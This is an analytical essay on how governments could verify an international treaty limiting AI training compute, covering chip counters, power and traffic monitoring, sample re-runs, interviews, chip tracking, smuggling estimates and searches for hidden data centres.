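A chip could also count its own operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the H100 already has counters for this, but engineers built them to find faults, and the operator's own software can access them. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most, including tamper-resistant counters, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take four more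 years for enough of the world's chips to have them. If development started today, negotiators could not rely on chip-level counting until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### A guard processor beside each chip

A quicker option is to leave the AI chip unchanged and put a small secure processor next to it, a design called FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee). A tamper-proof casing surrounds both, and in some versions it destroys the AI chip if anyone breaks in. The secure processor could count operations, save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with. It can be much slower and simpler than the AI chip, which makes it easier for two hostile governments to examine. Technicians could also add it to chips already in use.

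Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, but in April 2026 Ansari still listed the approach among those that need research and have no working prototype. He also points out that nobody has published a figure for how much a guard processor would slow the AI chip if all the chip's traffic passed through it.

A guard that can read a chip's memory can read model weights, so the host has to trust it completely. Some designs could also stop a chip that lacks a valid licence. China would then have to accept that foreigners might be able to shut down its data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, which would reduce the danger if the approval system were secure.

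### Limiting and recording network traffic

Large training runs send far more data between groups of chips than inference does. In a training run, the groups work on separate batches of text, and after each step they have to combine the corrections they calculated for the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, these corrections come to about two terabytes per group at every step. During inference, each group can answer its own users, so the groups have nothing to combine, and only text goes in and out.

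Scher and Thiergart propose to exploit this by dividing a site into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to everything else. An outside link of one gigabit per second would be fast enough for a pod to serve users without noticeable delay. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second and each token takes up 200 bytes with its packaging, the pod sends about 0.4 gigabits per second. Training would be far slower, because sending two terabytes of corrections over the same link at each step would take four and a half hours. A run of 10,000 steps would need about five years for communication alone.

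Inspectors could enforce this limit with ordinary network equipment, visits and cameras, without looking at code, which makes it one of the best options if governments need something soon. However, it would hamper legitimate services that send images or video. Its effectiveness also depends on how much data training has to send, and researchers are working on ways to train across distant sites with far less traffic. A method that needed a hundredth of the data would reduce those five years to less than three weeks. The limit would also be ineffective if the threshold were low, because a single pod working alone could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months.

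Inspectors could also record traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for a gateway on every cable that connects a site to the outside world. The gateway calculates a "hash" of the passing data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but can't be used to reconstruct them. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints, while the operator stores the data. Later, the inspectors can pick any fingerprint and require the operator to produce the matching data at a secure facility. The operator can't substitute false data, because they would have a different fingerprint.

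The gateway would not stop a secret training run, but it would make it hard to smuggle the resulting model out of the building. Smuggling would still be possible because an AI model's answers vary slightly with rounding in the chips, and a cheat could hide about a tenth of a bit in each token without failing a later check. At a site with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in under three days. Exactly repeatable answers would close most of this gap, and in April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software for producing them. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway, but they expect that a small team of engineers could make a demonstration device in a few months.

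### Re-running samples of the work

The operator could keep records detailed enough for an inspector to repeat the work. For a training run, these would include the data, the settings, the random numbers and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The inspector would pick a short stretch of the run, repeat the training from one saved copy and check whether the result matches the next. For inference, the inspector would repeat a user's request and compare the new answer with the recorded one.

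Inspectors need surprisingly few samples. If a share f of the work is something other than what the operator declared, and they check n random samples, the chance of catching at least one false declaration is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If the share f is 1% and inspectors take n = 300 samples, their confidence is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The formula does not depend on the size of the site. If the share is 0.1%, inspectors need about 3,000 samples for the same confidence.

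The number of samples inspectors need therefore depends on the threshold. A secret run of 10^27 FLOP would use nearly 80% of what the Chinese site can do in a year, and two random samples would have a 95% chance of exposing it. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 0.08%, and inspectors would need about 3,800 samples for the same chance of exposing it.

The formula holds only under conditions that a dishonest operator would try to break. An operator who trains a model in secret will not file a record of it, so a sample of the operator's records would never include it, and f would be zero. Inspectors would have to pick a chip and an hour themselves and demand the matching record. They would also have to choose after the records were final, or the operator could alter the relevant ones.

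Even then, the check has to detect false records. If it detects only half of them, the chance of catching the cheat with 300 samples drops from 95% to 78%. If the operator can make forgeries that always pass, the chance is zero however many samples the inspectors take. Baker and colleagues report that operators may be able to fake records of training that never happened, and list better tests for such fakes among the open problems.

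Honest operators could also fail checks. If rounding differences made 1% of an honest site's records fail, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, the same as at a site that had falsified 1% of its records. Inspectors could not treat a single mismatch as proof of cheating, and would need to check a larger sample or look more closely at the record that failed.

A successful re-run proves that the declared work is real, but the chips may have done other work as well. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that should take 10^25 FLOP. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so the true total could legitimately be 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use the extra 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a secret project. To rule that out, inspectors would need an independent measure of how heavily the chips were used.

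### What a power meter can show

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter looks like the ideal independent measure. The inspectors own it, it sits outside the chip, and it reveals very little about what a model contains. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation such a meter could miss. The total energy is

E = (r_d × C_d) + (r_h × C_h) + E_0,

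where C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the energy per operation of each, and E_0 is overhead such as the power an idle chip draws. The inspectors know E and C_d. They do not know the other quantities exactly, because the energy per operation depends on things the operator controls, including the numbers the chip multiplies.

A cheat would run the declared work as cheaply as possible, let the inspectors assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. The largest amount that fits is

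C_h = [(highest r_d − lowest r_d) × C_d + uncertainty in E_0] ÷ lowest r_h.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. An operation in the declared 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, while a hidden one in a simpler 8-bit format could use as little as 0.51. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, and the chip can do hidden work equal to another 116% while its total energy use stays plausible. The hidden work can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run twice as fast, so they fit in the remaining 58% of the time. This is an upper limit that a real cheat might not reach, but the researchers built runs that hid 41% and used the same energy as runs with no hidden work.

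Power readings are much more useful if the inspectors also re-run the declared work on their own chips, which shows them how much power it should use. If they also know the operator's clock speed, the hidden share can be at most 34%. No method ready for use today can establish that speed, and without it the limit stays near 100%. If they can further assume that the hidden work is a realistic AI model and that the chip never goes cold, the limit falls to 5.9%.

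Nobody has tested whether these figures hold for a whole site. If they do, and an H100 peaks at 10^15 operations a second, a hidden share of 5.9% at the Chinese site would allow up to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP a year. That is about a fifth of Forethought's threshold, so the inspectors could be satisfied, but it is nearly 200 times the limit in the treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Inspectors could instead look at the pattern of the current, which differs between kinds of work. In training, the chip pauses its heavy arithmetic at the end of each step to update the weights, and power use dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cables of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. They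 then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. The best disguise made small updates to a few added weights between long stretches of inference, and the software caught it only 48–88% of the time. After they added a rule to look for the dip, it caught at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so a run of 290 days would take between 400 and 940 days.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests the method in the last row of the table. The software learned what permitted work looks like on one chip and raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip at the Chinese site gave them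 that often, the inspectors would face about 11,000 an hour.

An operator would do better to tamper with the recordings of permitted work that are used to set the alarm level. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the software completely missed his best-hidden training run, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors could test the alarm by planting some training themselves, but it still reacted to obvious training, so the planted run would have to be as well hidden as the one they feared. They would therefore have to watch the recordings being made. They would also have to repeat them on several days, because an alarm level set from a single session flagged 29% of honest inference from other days.

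Both experiments used a single chip, and the model in Kimpson's had only 168 million weights. A real site runs many models on thousands of chips, and inspectors may get access only to the meter for the whole building. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), training is harder to detect at that meter than at the chip. So far researchers have studied this only in simulations of data centres.

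### Asking the staff

Inspectors could regularly interview people who work at the site, since they may know about a secret run. Nuclear inspectors already do this, and it requires no new equipment. Interviews could also expose attempts to defeat the other checks, since somebody has to swap the chips or falsify the records. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and it is hard to get that many people to lie consistently. To protect secrets, the two governments could agree in advance on a narrow list of questions.

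Baker and colleagues are unsure how well this would work. A government could share the secret with only a few carefully chosen people and watch them closely. It may soon need fewer people for the project, because AI systems such as OpenAI's Sol are taking over the work. Someone still has to approve the project and keep the building running, but a secret kept by a dozen loyal officials is much harder to uncover than one shared by a thousand engineers.

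### Convincing a rival without giving away secrets

Checks that provide stronger proof of compliance tend to expose more sensitive information. A rival learns little that matters from a chip count, but someone who can re-run a training step has the weights, the data and the method. A company whose commercial model was exposed in this way could lose billions of dollars' worth of research. If the model is military, the requests that officers send to it might reveal their plans. A government may therefore refuse an inspection even if it is keeping its promise, and a rival cannot easily tell whether the government is protecting secrets or hiding a violation.

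An exclusive lab would partly ease this problem. If its members have really stopped frontier training at home, the most valuable weights belong to the lab, and the members already share them. But the members' own sites would still hold military systems and their citizens' data. To stay in good standing, a country outside the lab would have to open its sites to inspectors without getting a share in the lab's models in return.

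One proposal is for both governments to build the inspection equipment jointly. They would agree on a simple published design, watch its manufacture, and take random devices apart to look for additions. The host would control how much data each device could send. The weak point is examining the finished chips. A survey by Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable state. Cankaya and colleagues, who cite the survey, try to avoid needing a jointly trusted processor in their own gateway. Each side supplies some of the parts, and passive splitters in the optical fibre give it a copy of the light so that it can check what the other side's parts are doing. This avoids the hardest problem, but it still requires the host to have no other way of getting data out of the building, which only physical inspections can establish.

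Cryptography might remove the need to show inspectors the data. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can convince an inspector that a statement is true, such as that a particular program produced a particular model, without revealing the program or the model. Kimpson and colleagues describe several gaps in such methods. Proofs of training require the operator's cooperation, and operators can pass some proofs of inference with little computation by using a "hollow" model that does not do the real work. Other schemes prove only that at least the declared amount of computation took place. An inspector looking for a secret run needs an upper limit on computation, which a proof about the declared work cannot provide.

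The third proposal is a neutral computing site, which researchers call a trusted cluster. The inspectors supply the computers and guard them against tampering. The host controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and searches everyone who leaves. The cluster runs the inspectors' tests on the host's data and releases only a short answer. If every test ends in a pass or a fail, 300 tests reveal 300 bits, whereas a model with a trillion weights takes up about 16 trillion bits.

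This seems the most promising of the three, because each side can protect what it cares about with guards and walls that it understands. Baker and colleagues still list building one as an open problem. To repeat work done on Huawei chips exactly, the inspectors would want Huawei chips, which they do not trust. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software costs about 10,000 times as much as using the real one, which would be practical only for tiny samples. The inspectors could have the host adapt its code to run on the inspectors' chips, but the results would then match only approximately, and the host could pass off signs of cheating as differences between the chips.

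Governments could also accept more exposure in return for simpler technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could read the code running on the chips, and suggest that these inspectors might live at the site with limited contact with home. Washington or Beijing would need unusual trust, or fear, to agree to this.

### The experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union once had a similar disagreement about nuclear tests. A treaty they signed in 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but the American government doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately enough and held off ratifying it. The Soviet Union wanted to rely on earthquake sensors far from the explosion, while the United States preferred to lower a cable into the ground near the bomb and work out the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed it. The cable method was more direct,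 but it meant letting foreign scientists work close to a nuclear weapon.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested two methods of measuring the yield of nuclear explosions. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The two governments then negotiated detailed rules for both methods. The rules let the country conducting the test block signals that could have revealed how its weapon worked. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force in December 1990, 16 years after it was signed.

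The experiment settled a dispute that the two sides could not have resolved by argument alone, and did so before the treaty depended on the answer. But it was easier than anything inspectors would face at a data centre, because a nuclear explosion has a single yield, which both sides could measure physically. Neither host was trying to hide anything, whereas an equivalent experiment for AI would have to include deliberate attempts to cheat.

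The American and Chinese governments could start with one server each and a model whose weights are already public, so that neither risked exposing secrets. Each country's team would bring its own probes and re-running equipment to the other's site. The host would run inference for a month and insert some training, disguised however it liked, at times it had written in a sealed list beforehand. Both teams would then open the list and count the training runs the visitors had caught, the ones they had missed, and the false alarms. A second group of visitors could spend the same month trying to extract a mock secret that the host had planted. If the methods worked on one server, the teams could repeat the trial on a pod of 128 chips and then on a whole building.

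## Finding programmes that states hide

Seals, power meters and re-run samples work only at sites that inspectors know about. A government that wanted to break an exclusive lab's rules could declare most of its data centres, pass every inspection there and train the forbidden model somewhere else. The other members would have to find that site and stop the work before the model was finished.

### The timing condition

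Breakout time is the time from the start of a violation to the forbidden capability. Detection time is the time from the start of the violation to evidence good enough to act on. After that, governments still need time to decide what to do, and their response needs time to take effect. An agreement protects its members only if

detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time.

Suppose a hidden training run takes 100 days. If intelligence agencies have proof after 60 days, governments debate what to do for another 30, and the response takes 20, the model will be finished ten days before the response is complete. Finding the site two weeks sooner would leave enough time to stop the run, but so would agreeing on the response in advance.

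Breakout time also depends on what the treaty forbids. If it forbids only the training run, breakout time starts when the run does. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep chips outside monitored sites if their combined computing power exceeds that of 16 H100s, which are worth about $500,000. Under that rule the violation begins when a state starts to collect chips, so breakout time also includes the months it spends gathering them and fitting out a building. xAI, an American AI company, installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, working openly and in a hurry. A secret project would probably take longer. An exclusive lab could adopt the same rule with a higher limit.

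A state that steals the lab's weights can skip all this. It gains the capability as soon as it has them, so a search for hidden chips would come too late. The timing condition is therefore useful only if the lab can keep its weights secure.

### What nuclear inspectors count

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), all but ten states have committed by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Those states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors check the declarations by measuring the material, verifying the layout of facilities and keeping the facilities under surveillance.

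The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspectors' work around two measures. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a state to make one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The "timeliness goal" is how soon inspectors should be able to detect that this much is missing. It is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into a weapon.

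A compute threshold resembles a significant quantity, but governments have not agreed on one, and they have no timeliness goal for AI. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, whereas the computation needed for a given AI capability may fall by a factor of 2 to 50 every year. Inspectors can also weigh plutonium again next month, but a finished training run leaves behind only a model that anyone can copy. Physicists know fairly well how long it takes to make a bomb from plutonium, but nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

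Negotiators could still adopt a provisional unit. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 in a day, so a run at Forethought's threshold of 10^27 FLOP takes 29 million chip-days. The length of the run is then

29 million ÷ number of hidden chips = days of training.

A timeliness goal would depend on how many chips inspectors could fail to account for. If 290,000 might be missing, they would have to assume that the run could take as little as 100 days.

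### How large a hidden site would be

The 290,000 chips would need about 400 megawatts (MW) of power, at 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. That is about 40% of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

These figures are for the H100, a chip from 2022. Nvidia rates it at about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the calculation assumes the run gets 40% of the chip's peak speed, which is normal. The newer B200 is a little over twice as fast and draws about 1,000 watts instead of 700. If each chip sustained 10^15 useful operations a second, the run would need about 116,000 chips and, at roughly 2 kilowatts each, 230 MW. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, as some developers do, could halve both the chip count and the power again.

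A smuggling case provides a rough check on how much power a hidden site would need. American authorities accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts as about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), servers of that value would need over 100 MW. That is at least 1.25 kilowatts per chip but only 0.7 per H100-equivalent, so a hidden site with that mix of chips could need only about 200 MW, and a search only for 400 MW sites could miss it.

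Better algorithms would shrink the site much further. The table shows how many H100s a 100-day run would need as the compute required to match today's 10^27 FLOP falls. The last column compares these numbers with a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents in April 2026.

| Training run | When it would match 10^27 FLOP today | H100s | Power | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | Now | 290,000 | 400 MW | 1.4% |
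| 3.3 × 10^26 | After one year, if needs fall 3-fold a year | 96,000 | 135 MW | 0.5% |
| 10^26 | After one year, if they fall 10-fold | 29,000 | 40 MW | 0.14% |
| 10^25 | After two years, if they fall 10-fold | 2,900 | 4 MW | 0.014% |
| 4 × 10^23 | After two years, if they fall 50-fold | 116 | 0.16 MW | 0.0006% |

A real project would need more chips or more time than this, because developers run many experiments before a large run and some runs fail. Even so, inspectors would have to look for a site that uses about as much power as an energy-intensive factory in the first row, and about as much as a supermarket in the last. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would need to find small sites from the start, since 290 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

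The last column also shows how accurate a world register of chips would have to be. The figure of 20 million comes from Epoch AI (2026). In April, Epoch AI corrected an error of about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, in its estimate of who owns the world's chips. That error was more than three times the size of the hidden cluster in the first row. Epoch AI works from public information, so a treaty body with access to sales records should be more accurate. But it would have to be nearly four times as accurate to notice a 10^27 run, and over 300 times as accurate to notice the 10^25 run two rows from the bottom.

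### Following the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart of MIRI recommend tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip as it leaves the factory.

Chips could also report their location. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) says this idea interests more and more American policymakers. A server at a known place sends the chip a request, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres. A slow reply is less informative, because a poor connection can also cause delay. Anyone who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else, and older chips without the feature could not reply at all.

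American export controls have been an unintended test of chip tracking. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. It gives a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. If one organisation controlled all the smuggled chips, it could complete a run at Forethought's threshold in 100 days at the bottom of that range, 44 days at the median and 18 days at the top.

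Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips mentioned in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and reduced the total to allow for false allegations and failed deliveries. It then scaled the result up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that the authorities and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling, with a median of 25%, partly because investigators catch about that share of tax evasion. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), and allowed for buyers who bypass the market. This gave 700,000.

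The two results are close, but they rely partly on the same press investigations. If those investigations missed a whole type of smuggling, both estimates would be too low and the combined range too narrow. Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It describes this as a distribution of possible outcomes, not a count. The research group C4ADS (2026) found diverted chips in six months of government records and considers its findings almost certainly an underestimate.

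Trade statistics offer independent evidence, because two countries record each shipment. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The method is cheap and needs no inspectors, but it worked because the Chinese authorities reported the imports honestly. They had little reason to hide them, since selling these chips is legal in China.

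It can take a long time to establish how many chips a company has. Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, according to Grunewald. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the American government's request and could not find about 50,000 of them. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it had found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

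McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that Nvidia had reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list as early as June 2025, but that other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. In December 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive had testified to Congress, the number of chips diverted to China was still unknown. Those eighteen months were long enough for five consecutive 100-day runs.

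It is hard to know how far this experience carries over to a treaty. Treaty inspectors could demand entry to warehouses, and every member would have promised to help them. But the smugglers had to deceive only a foreign government, and they advertised to customers, which is how journalists found them. A state hiding its own programme would control the customs service and the police and would not need to advertise. Epoch AI's assumed detection rate of 25% could be much too high for such a state.

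A register would also not show who is using a chip. Megaspeed's known business was renting chips in South-East Asia to Chinese companies, which was generally legal. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. American rules issued in November 2026 forbid Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the chips they may not buy. Under a treaty, a run on rented chips would take place at a declared site, so the checks described earlier would have to catch it.

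### Looking for the building

A 400 MW data centre needs heavy power lines or its own generators, and because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat, it also needs rows of large cooling units. Satellites can photograph all of these, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. Epoch AI already maps American data centres from satellite images, building permits and other local documents, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes.

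Permits and local records make data centres far easier to find in the United States than in a country that wants to hide them. A government can put a site where heavy power use is normal and keep it out of public documents. National electricity statistics wouldn't reveal a 400 MW site in China, where it would account for about 0.04% of average consumption, but they might in Luxembourg, where it would account for roughly half. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six main layers of verification, and such images are less useful for smaller sites. Quartz reports that Chinese companies have planned to put more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips into some three dozen data centres in the western deserts, an average of about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW per site. A site of that size is easy to mistake for an ordinary commercial data centre.

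Power figures are more useful when combined with sales records. In the Supermicro case, a firm in Bangkok reportedly received servers that would have needed over 100 MW. Grunewald points out that all the data centres in Thailand together had only a few hundred MW, so anyone who compared the two numbers would have had good reason to ask where the servers were going. Inspectors could make the same comparison for every country each month.

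*AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes a system of this kind, modelled on how banks look for money laundering. It would combine procurement records with other data so that several weak clues could point to one site. Suppose that 1% of the suspicious buildings in a country hide AI chips, and that analysts have three independent clues, each five times as likely at a hidden site as at an innocent one. If a building shows all three, the odds that it hides chips rise from 1:99 to 125:99, a probability of 56%. That is ample reason to ask for a visit but far from enough to punish anyone. The calculation only works if the clues are independent. High power use and waste heat, for instance, count as one clue because the first always causes the second.

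The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for "challenge inspections", in which inspectors visit a site that another member suspects. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about such visits in 1963 while negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so someone would have had to go and look. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

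Such quotas strongly affect the chance of finding a secret project. If it could be in any one of 36 similar buildings and inspectors chose at random, seven visits would have a 19% chance of finding it and three visits an 8% chance. Good intelligence would improve those odds. An inspection is also more conclusive for AI than it was for underground tests, because inspectors who get inside can see whether the chips are there. A building with 290,000 chips would hold about 36,000 servers, too many to remove quickly. A site with 2,900 chips would hold about 360 servers, and its owners might clear it in a few days while diplomats argued over access.

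### People who know

Spies and insiders can find a site of any size. In September 2009 the American, British and French governments revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, more than two years before the plant began to enrich uranium. The evidence came early enough to leave time for a response, as the timing condition requires. But intelligence evidence is hard to share. Baker and colleagues note that third parties have difficulty verifying it, and a government that reveals how it knows something may lose the source.

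A whistleblower programme would give staff a safe way to report a violation to the inspectors. To work in a country that punishes leaks, it would probably have to include money, a secure channel and asylum for the whistleblower's family. Baker and colleagues recommend keeping reports private and narrow in scope, so that states need not fear losing unrelated secrets. They consider such programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

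The formula for random samples of a site's records also gives the chance that somebody reports a secret project. If each informed person has a 0.3% chance of doing so in a given year, a project with 1,000 informed staff has a 95% chance of exposure that year, and one with 50 has a 14% chance. The formula probably overstates the chance of exposure, because a government can separate its staff so that few understand what they are working on. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed tens of thousands of people from the 1970s. Western governments had suspicions but did not learn its scale until one of its directors defected in 1989.

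### How much a state could hide

The most detailed estimate for a covert AI project comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down together. Under the plan, companies in several countries keep developing AI openly and under limits, rather than leaving it to an exclusive lab, and the two governments watch for secret projects.

The group's study of such projects, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, considers a Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the deal. Assuming both sides are competent, the study estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in under three weeks.

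The absolute number is so large because the scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world by the start of 2029, ten times the stock of April 2026. If inspectors missed 1.4% of the April 2026 stock, they would miss about 280,000 chips, just short of what the 100-day run needs. At the same error rate, they would miss 2.8 million in 2029. As the stock grows, a register would have to become more accurate every year to stop the largest cluster a state could hide from growing.

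The study's figure covers the chips a state could divert at the start, before anyone has had time to discover the project. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that such a project would both stay hidden and advance fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating would not be worth it. A hidden project would have a small fraction of the world's computing power and would be competing with developers who keep advancing. An exclusive lab that continued to build better models would have the same advantage over a hidden project, but under a complete halt, even a small secret project would be the only one making progress.

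These numbers are still weak support for a treaty. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. One reader objected that a project with so many chips could rediscover the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to pursue. The 10% estimate also combines the chance that a project stays hidden with the chance that it moves fast, and negotiators need to know each separately. If the project would almost certainly be found but could move fast, they should shorten the time to decide and respond. If it could stay hidden for years but would move slowly, they should focus on keeping better algorithms away from it.

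### Training spread over many small sites

A forbidden run may not need one enormous building, which would make the timing condition harder to meet. With DiLoCo, a method developed at Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, instead of exchanging corrections with the others after every step. The sites then combine their changes and continue from the result. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges the weights in portions instead of all at once. It matched the quality of normal training for models with billions of weights while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth, according to the AI research newsletter Import AI (2025).

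A state could split a training run among many sites so that neither the buildings nor the data traffic would look unusual. Suppose it divided its 290,000 chips among 58 sites of 5,000, with each site drawing 7 MW. If the run takes 10,000 steps in 100 days, sites that exchanged weight updates every hundred steps would do so once a day. For a model with a trillion weights, each update would be about two terabytes, which a commercial line of 10 gigabits per second can carry in 27 minutes.

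The method may not work this well for the largest models. Prime Intellect used an open version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1 across separate locations, but that model had 10 billion weights, a hundredth of the number in this example. Training would probably become less efficient with more sites, as their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. It would then take longer, giving inspectors more time to find the sites.

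The stronger reply is that spreading out the chips does not reduce their number, so a register that can reveal 290,000 missing chips will do so wherever they are. This is the main reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings. More sites also mean more staff, deliveries and landlords, and so more chances of discovery. If inspectors had an independent 5% chance of finding each site, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 58. At 1% per site, that chance would be 44%.

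Finding one site, however, would prove little unless the treaty made the site itself illegal. The 5,000 undeclared chips found there would need at least 16 years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. If the treaty limited undeclared chips, the site would be a violation and inspectors would not have to prove what the chips were for. Under the limit of 16 chips per site that Scher and colleagues propose, a state would need some 18,000 separate sites to run 290,000 chips without breaking the rule. But a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP would need only 18 sites, so the limit offers little protection against runs near their own threshold.

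### Chips bought before the agreement

A perfect record of every new chip would not reveal chips that a state had set aside before the record began. Governments would probably negotiate for a year or more, and any that planned to cheat could stockpile chips in that time.

Existing chip stocks are large. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. An H200 calculates at the same speed as an H100, so these chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 48 days. Reporters knew about this stock because the chips were there for a legal sale. Chips that a government had bought for a secret purpose would presumably have been harder for them to count.

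Scher and colleagues would begin by having domestic police and intelligence agencies search for existing chips, using past sales records, compulsory declarations by owners, power consumption data, whistleblowers' tips and challenge inspections. Past sales records are the most promising source, since Nvidia and its few competitors know roughly how many chips they have made. But the Megaspeed audit shows that a manufacturer's records can trace chips only as far as its customer's warehouse. Members could offer an amnesty for chips declared in the first year, so that companies which had bought smuggled chips would have no reason to keep hiding them. That would help to distinguish black-market buyers from a deliberate state programme.

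A hidden stock of chips could remain dangerous as it aged, even though chips fail and newer ones do more work per watt, because better algorithms need less computation to reach the same result. Today, 29,000 H100s would take nearly three years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. After one year of tenfold algorithmic progress, they could match the result in 100 days. The stock would lose its value only if the world's algorithms stopped improving or the state running the project could not obtain the improvements.

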